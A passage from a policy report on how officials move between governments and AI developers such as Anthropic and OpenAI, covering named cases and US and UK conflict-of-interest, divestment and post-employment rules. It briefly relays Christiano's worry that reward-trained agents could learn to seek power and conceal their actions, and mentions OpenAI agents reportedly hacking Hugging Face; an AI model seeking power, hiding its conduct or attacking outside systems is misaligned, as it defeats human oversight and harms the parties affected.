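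Nobody has accused Clifford of acting improperly, and his record in government does not suggest he was working for Anthropic. He finished the AI plan more than a year and a half before he took the job, and the resulting fund was meant to build up British AI companies. Darling's group, The New Contract, found that more than a third of the money had gone to companies with American owners, but that would be a failure of policy rather than a favour to Anthropic. The better complaint is that one company can now use what Clifford learned, at public expense, about how Whitehall makes AI policy.

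### Rishi Sunak and George Osborne

Sunak became a part-time senior adviser at Anthropic in 2025, before Clifford joined, and also has a role at Microsoft. At the time, former ministers had to seek official advice before taking a job, and the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) shows what British officials thought an AI company might gain from a former prime minister.

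The committee did not think the job was a reward for anything Sunak had done in office, because he had made no decisions specific to Anthropic and had met the company only once in a small group, at a round table in May 2023. He had been out of office for 14 months and the government had changed, so most of what he knew was going out of date, but the committee could not be sure that all of it was obsolete.

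The committee was strictest about access. It thought that if Sunak started any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf, it would be impossible to remove the suspicion of lobbying.

Sunak told the committee that he was a natural fit because of his background in finance and technology and his understanding of geopolitics and economics, not because of his time in office. But very few people who have worked in finance and studied at Stanford have also led a G7 government. He promised to advise Anthropic only internally, on strategy and world affairs, and to give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had set up. Giving away his pay removes most of his financial reason to please Anthropic, but it does not change what the company gains from having him as an adviser.

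The limits on his role and on lobbying lasted two years from his last day as a minister and ended in July 2026, about two months before Clifford joined. The ban on using privileged information has no end date.

George Osborne, who was chancellor of the exchequer until 2016, works for OpenAI on its partnerships with governments. His inside knowledge of policy was almost a decade out of date when he started, but ministers in many countries will return his calls, and that sort of standing seems to last longer than a contact with any particular official.

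### Paul Christiano

On 9 September 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Clifford's job, the non-profit that controls OpenAI said Paul Christiano was joining its board. He and Clifford both served on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board in 2023. But Christiano is a researcher, and he has worked for or advised nearly every kind of organisation involved in testing AI.

He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He left to start the Alignment Research Center. He also once lived with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Financial News, which drew partly on the Financial Times.

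Christiano served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic (2026) describes as an independent body designed to help the company achieve its public benefit mission. He left the trust in 2024 to join the US institute. When he began testing models for the government, he had past formal ties to two of the companies that built them.

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported, citing at least two unnamed sources, that employees of the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They worried that he might compromise the agency's objectivity because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously. The Commerce Department appointed him the following month.

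The staff objected more to Christiano's ideas than to his former employers. An official who thinks AI could be catastrophic may well choose different tests from one who mainly worries about discrimination or fraud, whichever company trained them. Their objection was reasonable to debate, but it is different from saying that Christiano would favour OpenAI or Anthropic. The usual remedies for a conflict of interest, such as selling shares, would not address an objection to his ideas.

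Christiano designed and ran tests of leading models at the institute and stayed on when Trump replaced Biden. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards.

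The committee has some formal influence. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it promised to put safety decisions ahead of financial considerations, according to Fortune (2025), and an agreement with California's attorney general gave the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, the right to attend all the company's board meetings. The committee already included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

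#### What the recusal removes

Christiano has kept a government post as a senior technical adviser. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, he has committed to recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations", which covers every developer's models. Financial News reported a narrower promise, covering evaluations only when they are part of work related to OpenAI. It also reported that he had left the institute for another Commerce Department office, but the Foundation's page lists him as still at the institute.

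That wording bars him from most of the work he had been doing. Testing models is the institute's main activity, and the Foundation itself presented it as the main part of his government experience. He can no longer help test a new model from Anthropic or Google, even though OpenAI has nothing to do with either. The restriction makes sense, because a director of OpenAI shouldn't be examining a competitor's unreleased product. But the government has lost much of the help of an expert it would struggle to replace.

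Christiano can still advise on questions that involve no particular model, such as how to do alignment research or how quickly AI might improve. It is less clear whether he can advise on general standards, because there are so few frontier developers that any standard for testing frontier models will affect OpenAI. The one-sentence footnote does not settle whether "OpenAI-related matters" includes such standards. If they are included, he has little left to advise on; if not, a director of OpenAI may be helping to write standards for OpenAI and its rivals.

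Recusal also doesn't cover the period before it starts. The studies of patent examiners and credit analysts found that leniency came before the move, while the job was still a prospect. Christiano worked on testing frontier models for more than two years, and the announcement doesn't give the dates when OpenAI first approached him or when he stopped that work. There is no sign that he went easy on the company. But McDonald was able to tell MPs the day officials learned of Clifford's plans, and the US government could publish the equivalent date for Christiano.

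His conflict of interest is in some ways more serious than Clifford's, because the US institute tests OpenAI's models, while ARIA only buys from Anthropic. But his recusal is much broader than the one Clifford first agreed to. His job at OpenAI is also to oversee its safety work, while Clifford's at Anthropic is to represent the company to governments.

#### What OpenAI gains

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and said these were subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

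He was worried about permanently losing control of AI. He argued that companies may soon fully automate AI research, perhaps within several months and perhaps not for several years. Improvements in AI would then produce more and better automated researchers, who would make further improvements, and the field might advance more in six months than it has in almost a decade. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which he thought could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Faster progress would make that problem harder to solve and leave less time to solve it.

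He believes that governments will have to coordinate to reduce the risk, but that developers can do a great deal on their own first, including slowing down. He might have said much the same as a government adviser, which suggests that he brought his own ideas to OpenAI rather than adopting the company's.

OpenAI still benefits from having Christiano on its safety committee, whatever disclaimers he attaches, because appointing a well-known pessimist answers critics better than appointing a loyalist. In return, Christiano gets some leverage, because his public resignation would probably hurt OpenAI more than his arrival helped it. How much he can change from inside depends on whether the committee is willing to hold up something the company wants to do.

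Christiano may also have to deal with some of his own past work. In August METR, which grew out of the organisation he founded, published the first independent findings on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He now sits on the committee that oversees the safety practices involved in such incidents.

### Moves from Washington to Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US institute when it signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. She left government early in 2025 and joined Anthropic within months. Of all these cases, hers is most like a patent examiner joining a firm after deciding its applications. But the institute announced both agreements on the same day, so the agreements aren't evidence that she favoured one company. At Anthropic she has worked on getting its models to charities, schools and health organisations, where her contacts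 are less obviously useful than they would be in lobbying.

Tarun Chhabra worked on technology and national security at President Biden's National Security Council before moving to Anthropic to lead its national security policy. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, became an outside adviser to the company. Trump officials later held these hires against Anthropic.

In February 2026, Anthropic added a Republican, Chris Liddell, to its board of directors. Liddell was a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his record in technology, public service and governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). He had also been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, so he would have been an unsurprising choice for a corporate board even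 without his political ties. Those ties probably helped, since the appointment came four months after a public quarrel between Anthropic and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks.

The time between the public job and the company job varies enormously, and it gives a rough idea of what each company was getting.

| Person | Most recent public role | Company role | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser, US institute | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | None; he has kept both |
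| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA | Managing director, Anthropic | None; the jobs overlapped for two months |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US institute | Anthropic staff | Months |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Anthropic staff | Months |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser | OpenAI staff | About a year |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | Adviser, Anthropic | 14 months |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Director, Anthropic | Five years |
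| George Osborne | Chancellor of the exchequer | OpenAI staff | More than nine years |

People near the top of the table had current knowledge of how their governments were handling AI. Osborne and Liddell had almost no such knowledge, at least from their old posts, and instead brought reputation and experience. Luechinger and Moser's work on European Commissioners suggests that investors value current knowledge more highly.

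### The count of former Biden officials

Well-known cases give a misleading picture of which companies hire officials. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had identified 98 senior members of the Biden administration in the AI industry by 3 August, and the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reported more than 100 nine days later. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, more than any other company. Anthropic, which gets most of the attention, had hired 14, and Meta had hired nine.

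The group searched for former executive branch employees who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, then checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It judged seniority by job title and scope of work. It defined the industry very broadly, including chipmakers, defence contractors that build AI, consultancies with AI clients, lobbying groups and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups. About a third of the total, 36 people, went to the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

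A president fills about 4,000 political posts, and the tracker also includes some career officials. A hundred people is therefore perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of those who could have moved, though the share must be higher among officials who dealt with technology. The group did not count moves to banks, law firms or universities. Without such a count, nobody can say whether AI companies attract more former officials than other rich industries, or were simply where the well-paid policy jobs were in 2025 and 2026.

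The Revolving Door Project is openly a campaigning organisation. It wants the next Democratic administration to keep people with senior industry jobs out of high-level posts, especially those dealing with AI policy or government purchases. It concedes that the Trump administration's cuts pushed out some officials who might otherwise have stayed, but argues that such well-qualified people could have found work outside AI. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that those who chose AI did so to help companies gain political power, as the group implies.

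The jobs are more informative than the total. The OpenAI hires the group highlights include two former officials from the programme that subsidises American chip factories, a former Pentagon official who now runs the company's national security partnerships with the government, and another former Pentagon official who works on national security policy. These people are well placed to help sell AI to the government and get infrastructure built. Relatively few of the highlighted hires had worked on testing or safety rules. The research on defence appointees, whose former employers' shares rose, is probably a better guide to these moves than research on regulators.

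Hiring officials does not seem to replace ordinary lobbying. Anthropic, which has fewer former Biden officials than OpenAI, reported spending $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million.

### Where technical staff have gone

Technical staff at the testing bodies have received less press coverage when they left. Neither Irving nor Leung returned to a developer after UK AISI. Christiano joined OpenAI's non-profit board but did not return to its research staff.

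One reason may be that companies already employ many people who know how models work, so they have more to gain from hiring people who know how governments work. But these are a handful of senior people with unusual career options. Neither institute publishes where its staff go when they leave, so if many junior testers are moving to the developers, the public evidence would not show it.

### Can former officials make companies more responsible?

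Companies say that they need people who understand government. When OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, in November 2026, it said that he would help its teams understand the operational needs of national security institutions. This reasoning has some merit. An engineer who has never worked in government may not see why a testing body needs several weeks with a model, or why an official cannot rely on an assurance that nobody else can check. A former official can explain this in company meetings that no regulator attends, before a decision is made.

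Understanding the government as a customer helps a company sell more, but it is different from understanding a duty to the public, which may require the company to delay a product or publish something embarrassing. OpenAI's description of Driscoll's job is mainly about understanding the government as a customer, and so is most of what is known about the other national security hires.

Clifford gave a more public-spirited reason for his move, saying that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for a say in how their societies use it. He may well mean it, but his job is to deal with governments on Anthropic's behalf, and his success will presumably depend on how well those relationships serve the company.

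Christiano and Liddell are better examples for the defence, because a seat on a board or a safety committee comes with some power to say no. The most convincing evidence would be a costly decision that a company changed because a former official objected. Companies rarely disclose such changes, so the defence remains plausible but mostly untested.

People can also move quickly from overseeing a company to representing it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026. By August he was the company's first chief global affairs officer, responsible for its relations with the US government and others, according to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Clifford reports to him.

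## Conflict-of-interest rules for people moving in either direction

Britain and the United States both allow people to move between government and frontier AI developers, but with conditions. Someone joining government has to declare their interests and stay out of certain decisions, and may have to sell shares. Someone leaving government faces limits on dealing with former colleagues. Most of these conditions address financial conflicts of interest, which are the easiest to identify and remove.

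### Declaring interests

In Britain, board members of public bodies must declare any private interest, financial or otherwise, that might conflict or appear to conflict with their public duties. They must also declare any such interests held by close family. The department's permanent secretary then agrees with the appointee how to handle these interests.

Public disclosures of officials' interests vary in detail. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the UK science department (DSIT), names the AI companies in which UK AISI's chair had invested and explains what he did with each holding. The disclosure for Suzanne Ashman, who became managing partner of the government's AI investment arm in August 2026, is much less detailed. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) reports that she stands aside from decisions that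 might conflict with her interests, on terms agreed with the permanent secretary. It does not list those interests, so outsiders cannot check whether she is standing aside from the right decisions.

Senior American officials file financial reports that anyone can read. Lower-ranking staff whose work could create a conflict usually file confidential ones, so the public is unlikely to see what a typical model tester owns.

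### The American ban and its exceptions

The main American rule is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It bars executive branch officials from taking a substantial personal part, including by giving advice, in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of an official's spouse, minor child or business partner, or of any organisation the official works for or helps to run, including as a director. This is presumably one reason why Christiano agreed to stand aside from OpenAI's affairs when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

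The ban also covers any organisation with which the official is negotiating about a job. This partly addresses the problem that Tabakovic and Wollmann found at the patent office. But the examiners they studied were also lenient towards firms that never hired them, which suggests that the hope of a job can influence decisions before anyone discusses one. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI one day but has not approached the company breaks no law by testing its models.

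An official who owns shares in a developer can sell them, stand aside from matters affecting the developer, or ask for a waiver. The person responsible for appointing the official can grant a waiver in advance, in writing, if they judge the holding too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. The ethics office has also long exempted broad investment funds and holdings of up to $15,000 in a listed company. Anthropic's shares could not qualify for the $15,000 exemption until the company went public in November 2026.

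Congress lets officials who sell assets to remove a conflict of interest defer the capital gains tax. Suppose a researcher owns $10 million of shares that cost almost nothing. Selling them would normally bring a federal tax bill of about $2.4 million. With a "certificate of divestiture" from the ethics office, the researcher can put the whole $10 million into government bonds or approved funds and pay the tax only when selling those. The U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* also covers spouses and dependent children, but not part-time advisers classed as "special Government employees."

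### Ian Hogarth's shares

Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that grew into UK AISI in June 2023. DSIT judged that four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic; Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety; Lakera, which sells protection against attacks on AI systems; and Stability AI, known for its image generator. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT did not think he had to.

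He and the department fixed the sale price at what the shares were worth when he became chair. Otherwise he would have had a reason to want the companies' value to rise before he sold. The taskforce's own announcements might have raised it, for instance by naming a company as a partner. Any gain in those months went to the buyers, whom DSIT does not name.

Hogarth kept his shares in Stability AI, under arrangements that prevent him from gaining personally from them. DSIT does not explain why he did not sell. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell because there is no public market and the company can often block a transfer, so he may have been unable to. The arrangements remove most of his financial reason to favour Stability AI without requiring a sale.

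He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share the institute's confidential information with his outside interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, where he takes no part in buying or selling stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He has other investments that DSIT does not name and considers outside that scope. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on how DSIT defines the scope, which is difficult to do when so many technology companies build their products on AI models.

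Hogarth told The New York Times that the sale was "expensive" but the right choice, and that with a mortgage it "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

### What an early sale gave up

The size of Hogarth's stake is not public, so the cost can only be illustrated with an example. In early 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, a 0.1 per cent stake was worth about $4 million. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, which would make 0.1 per cent worth $900 million.

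That figure is too high, because the investor would no longer own 0.1 per cent. When a company raises money by selling new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole, which investors call dilution. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* (2026) gives the amounts raised and the resulting valuations for four rounds from March 2025 to May 2026:

- $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion
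- $13 billion at $183 billion
- $30 billion at $380 billion
- $65 billion at $965 billion

The new investors received between about 6 and 8 per cent of the company each time, calculated by dividing each amount by its valuation. Someone who bought nothing more would have kept about 75 per cent of their original share through these four rounds. Earlier fundraising and shares for staff would have reduced that share further.

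It is reasonable to assume that the investor's share halved, to 0.05 per cent, and Spark Capital's investment in Anthropic supports this. *Aposta de US$ 75 milhões na Anthropic já vale US$ 7 bilhões* (Rockweew, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's figures, reports that Spark put in $75 million in 2023 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that its position was worth $7 billion when the company was valued at $965 billion. The company's value had multiplied by 193 and Spark's money by about 93, so Spark kept roughly 48 per cent of its original share, assuming it neither bought nor sold in between.

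| Date | Anthropic's value | 0.1% stake, no dilution | Same stake, share halved by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $4 billion | $4 million | $4 million |
| May 2026, as forecast | $900 billion | $900 million | $450 million |
| May 2026, actual | $965 billion | $965 million | $483 million |
| November 2026, listing price | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | About $700 million |

Anthropic (2026) announced the May valuation. The last row uses the listing price of $83 a share. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, equated that price with $1.5 trillion. The row allows for a further 7 per cent dilution because Anthropic was selling about $105 billion of new shares to the public and to business partners. Two days later Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, valued the company at $1.1 trillion, although the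 share price had risen to about $85. The lower total must come from counting fewer shares, probably by leaving out staff options.

Whatever Hogarth's stake was, each dollar he received for it would have become about $112 by May 2026 at the forecast valuation, or $225 without dilution. These figures are before tax and rely on hindsight. The June 2023 price was supposed to be fair, and Anthropic could have failed. At the time, he gave up the chance of an enormous gain along with the risk of losing the money.

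### Whom divestment screens out

Academics and non-profit staff usually have nothing to sell, so a divestment rule costs them nothing, but employees of a successful developer can have a lot to sell. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average Anthropic employee's wealth at over $40 million, though a few very large fortunes raise that average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, relays estimates that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million.

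Selling shares may do little to deter someone that rich. Once the shares trade publicly and any restrictions on staff sales expire, an employee can sell at the market price. A researcher with $10 million in cash can also live comfortably on UK AISI's top salary of £145,000. The listing may therefore make it easier for governments to hire Anthropic staff, at least those who have been there for several years.

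The cost falls more heavily on recent recruits. Companies usually grant shares in stages over several years, and people who resign lose the shares they have not yet received. Collin Burns forfeited shares to take his brief job at the US institute. Tax relief does not help with forfeited shares, because there is nothing to sell. Employees of private companies may also struggle to find a buyer for their shares, as Hogarth perhaps did with Stability AI.

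American law also treats a spouse's shares as the official's own. If one partner takes a government job while the other still works at Anthropic, the couple cannot sell unvested shares, so the official would have to recuse themselves from work on Anthropic's models or get a waiver. At a body that tests only a handful of developers, recusal could exclude the official from a large part of the work.

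Requiring divestment also favours applicants with certain opinions. People who expect their company's shares to multiply again have the most to lose by selling, while people who think the company is overvalued, or are alarmed by what it is doing, have less to lose. The rule probably makes a testing body's staff slightly more sceptical of the industry than the full range of people it could have hired. Critics worried about capture might welcome that, but the rule also keeps out some researchers with the most up-to-date knowledge.

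### Standing aside from a former employer

American officials still have obligations after selling all their shares. *Personal and business relationships*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers officials who resigned from a company within the past year. They should not take part in a matter involving that company if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless an ethics official authorises it. Christiano left OpenAI about three years before he joined the US institute in 2024, so this rule did not prevent him from testing OpenAI's models when he arrived.

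The period doubles for anyone who received a "covered payment" from the former employer, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. This is broadly a payment of more than $10,000 that falls outside the company's normal pay arrangements and that the company decided on after learning about the government job. Releasing a departing employee's remaining shares early, as a favour, could count as a covered payment.

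The one-year rule applies to matters "involving specific parties", which would normally include testing one developer's model, but not to general policy. In one of the regulation's examples, a Labor Department employee may keep helping to draft safety legislation that will raise costs at their spouse's employer. Someone who left OpenAI last month and has no remaining financial ties could therefore help write a national testing standard for frontier models on their first day in government, but could not test an OpenAI model without permission.

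For people who kept their shares, Section 208's ban can extend to policies aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies. A standard for frontier models would probably qualify because so few companies train them.

An ethics official can let someone work on a former employer's case if the government's interest in their participation outweighs the doubts about their impartiality. The official may consider how hard it would be to give the work to somebody else. This will often be relevant at a testing body, where only two or three people may know how to run a particular test. The regulation also gives the example of a new SEC employee, who would probably have to stay out of an insider-trading investigation of a former firm but might be allowed to review one of its routine filings. By the same reasoning, a former Anthropic researcher might be allowed to run standard tests on Claude but not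 to investigate an incident that Anthropic had caused.

The ethics official does not have to record the decision in writing unless the employee asks, so if the US institute has let staff test their former employers' models, there may be no document showing it.

### Part-time and unpaid advisers

Under American law, "special Government employees" are people who work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay. Section 208 still applies to them, but several of the surrounding rules are looser.

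An adviser on an official advisory committee can get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. This test is easier than the ordinary one because a great enough need can outweigh even a large stake. Agencies must release these waivers on request, though they may withhold some details. White House advisers have received waivers too.

Another criminal law, section 209, bars outsiders from supplementing an official's government salary, but it exempts special Government employees and unpaid officials. A frontier developer could therefore lawfully keep a researcher on full pay while the researcher advised an agency in either role, provided the researcher stayed out of matters affecting the developer's finances.

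Special Government employees cannot defer the tax on a forced sale, so a part-time adviser with valuable shares has a good reason to keep them and ask for a waiver. Full-time officials have less reason to do so, even though they may have more influence over decisions.

These rules do not cover people who advise without holding a government position, so a chief executive who phones a minister, or a researcher whom officials consult informally, does not have to declare any interests under them. When Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before setting out his principles for an international agreement, everyone knew whom they worked for, which is some protection. An independent expert with shares in a developer could mislead officials more, because they might not know about the shares.

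### Limits on later jobs

Section 207 of the same US criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, permanently bars former officials from trying to influence the government, on someone else's behalf, about a specific case they were substantially involved in. The ban would stop Elizabeth Kelly from ever representing Anthropic to the government over its 2024 testing agreement with the US institute, assuming she worked on the agreement as the institute's director.

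Shorter bans cover less direct involvement. HUD's *Post Government Employment*, a summary from the US housing department, describes a two-year ban on cases that were under an official's responsibility in their last year of service, even if the official did no work on them. For one year, former senior officials also may not contact their old department to influence any matter. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*, the senior group includes people paid at least 86.5 per cent of a set rate for top officials, a threshold of roughly $195,000 in 2025. People can adapt to such a threshold, as the congressional staff in Wirsching's study did by keeping their pay just below a similar one.

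Section 207 mostly restricts former officials' contact with the government. Except in some trade and treaty negotiations, they can still tell colleagues at a company how their former agency makes decisions, whom to approach and what to say. The Senate studies suggest that contacts lose value quickly, so a one-year ban covers the period when they are most valuable. The ban does little to limit the use of knowledge about how government works.

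The British equivalent is the business appointment rules. They are meant to stop former officials and their new employers from gaining an unfair advantage from knowledge and contacts acquired in government, according to the Scottish Government's *Employment after government*. Unlike the American limits, they are not criminal law. Officials apply before taking an outside job and may receive conditions, such as the two-year lobbying ban on Sunak.

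The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which handled Sunak's case, closed on 13 October 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that advice on former ministers would now come from Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. The Civil Service Commission took over responsibility for the most senior civil servants and for special advisers, who are ministers' political staff. The commission also lets UK AISI hire specialists outside the normal process. According to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*, ministers thought the commission's recruitment experience made it suitable for overseeing departures too.

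The Civil Service Commission reviews few of the moves this report covers. Its remit starts at director general, one of the highest grades, and departments handle the "vast majority" of applications themselves, according to its *Advising on exits* (2025). A UK AISI researcher who wanted to join OpenAI would therefore normally apply to the institute's own department. That department has reasons to be lenient, because it needs OpenAI's cooperation and would find it harder to recruit if it made leaving difficult.

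The rules also depend on the job a person held. Outside experts, paid or unpaid, who advise ministers without becoming civil servants, special advisers or ministers fit none of the categories. Any limits on their next job would have to come from their terms of appointment, or from the code for board members if they chair a public body, as in Clifford's recusal at ARIA.

American presidents have sometimes added stricter limits through ethics pledges. *Executive Order 13989* (Biden, 2021) required every political appointee to sign one. According to the Interior Department's *Summary of Ethics Pledge for Political Appointees*, appointees promised that for two years, twice the normal period, they would stay out of specific matters involving a recent employer, including most meetings with that employer about official business. Career staff did not have to sign, so the pledge affected White House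 staff more than the government's model testers.

Trump cancelled Biden's ethics pledge on the first day of his second term and did not introduce a new one, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm*. His own first-term pledge had banned appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years, but he revoked it on his last day in office and released everyone who had signed, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions*. Pledges are weak protection against what people do after they leave government because a president can revoke them. The criminal laws still apply, since only Congress can change them.

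### Beliefs, friendships and habits of thought

The federal regulation partly covers friendship. It gives the example of a defence official who leads the testing of a new jet engine and whose lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. A best friend is not on the list of relationships that automatically raise a question of impartiality, but the official could reasonably decide to stand aside. This works for one close friend and one product, but it would be impossible to apply to a whole professional circle, because a tester may have studied, written papers or shared a house with people at every frontier developer. It also depends largely on officials reporting their own friendships.

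The rules deliberately exclude beliefs. Under a note to the regulation, they should not be read to mean that officials should stand aside because of their "political, religious, or moral views". An ethics office therefore has no business deciding the objection that staff raised to Christiano's links with effective altruism. The exclusion is sensible because a government that disqualified people for believing that AI could be catastrophic could equally disqualify people for believing that it could not, and nearly all knowledgeable candidates have an opinion on the question.

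Habits of thought are even harder to regulate, because the person may not notice them. No disclosure form would have revealed Irving's "AI lab blinders", and a year away from DeepMind's models would not have removed them. He attributed the change in his views to working in government, so keeping him away from his new colleagues would probably have slowed that change. An institute can do more by hiring people from several backgrounds and publishing its reasons for choosing one research programme over another, so that outsiders can notice options nobody inside considered.

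## How political disputes decide which company ties are acceptable in Washington

The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to direct the US institute in April 2026, and he was out within days, although the ethics rules would have let him serve with conditions. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which was fighting the Trump administration in court that spring. Other people with close ties to AI companies kept their government jobs through the same months, and some had far more power than the head of a small testing body.

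### The Collin Burns case

Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024 as a member of technical staff, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, which cited a LinkedIn profile. He previously led a study at OpenAI of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. This problem is similar to the one Irving designed debate to solve, and few people who have worked on it apply for government jobs.

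The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk, that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* put his time in the post at four days.

The Commerce Department gave a different account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in another direction, according to a story in the conservative Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). By this account, the department chose Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term, while Burns was still being onboarded, so Burns never properly started. The Daily Signal first reported that Burns would leave the institute, then changed its story.

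Both accounts can be true, because the department may have chosen Fall after the White House told it to find somebody else. The official gave no reason for the change. When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official said that his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. If so, the department replaced its chosen director with a temporary one, which would be odd if merit were the only consideration. But the official may only have been trying to make the resignation look planned. The Post's account is still more likely, because it explains why the department changed its mind so quickly.

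Burns forfeited Anthropic shares to take the job, but nobody has published how many. If his shares vested over four years, as they commonly do at technology companies, he had received about a third of them by April 2026 and lost the rest. The last funding round before he left valued the company at $380 billion. After allowing for dilution, shares at that price were worth about 3.4 times as much by the November listing. For example, someone who forfeited $5 million of shares in April would have given up about $17 million, although they would have had to stay until the end of 2028 to collect all of it.

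There were legitimate reasons to hesitate over Burns. Under the one-year rule on former employers, he would have had to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models until 2027 unless an ethics official authorised him. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, and a director barred from the most important test of the year would have been at a real disadvantage. Any administration might also hesitate to hire someone straight from a company it was facing in court. But his public profile listed his job at Anthropic, so the department could have weighed these concerns before it picked him.

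The White House does not seem to have applied a general rule against former company staff. Paul Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024, and he was testing models at the institute when Burns lost the top job there. Burns's tie was more recent, his post was more visible, and he arrived when Anthropic's relations with Washington were near their worst.

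### Anthropic's quarrel with the administration

According to 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*, the public quarrel began in October 2025, after Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk on the future of AI he had given at a Berkeley conference. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit it and hurt start-ups. He also objected to its hiring of Biden officials, including Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan.

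Sacks was partly right, since Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did. But the law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, so it is a poor way to hinder start-ups. The dispute also reflected an ordinary policy disagreement. Sacks wanted to stop states from regulating AI, while Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but was unwilling to wait for Congress to write one.

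When a Bloomberg columnist suggested that the administration was targeting Anthropic for its principles, Sacks replied that the company had chosen to present itself as the administration's foe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered by listing what the company and the White House had in common, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. He mentioned its federal contracts, its support for Trump's AI Action Plan, its wish for a national standard and its hiring of senior officials from Trump's first administration. Amodei thus pointed to the company's Trump hires rather than arguing that a former official's party was irrelevant. Four months later, the company appointed another former Trump official, Chris Liddell, to its board.

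The next dispute was over contract terms. Anthropic told the Pentagon its models could not be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court. The White House at one point considered an order to remove Anthropic's products from the whole government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

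That was roughly the situation when Commerce picked Burns. Yet in April 2026 the government was more interested in Anthropic's model, Mythos, than in the company's former researcher. Agencies were already testing Mythos because it was too capable to ignore, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using it, and the White House was starting to repair relations with Anthropic.

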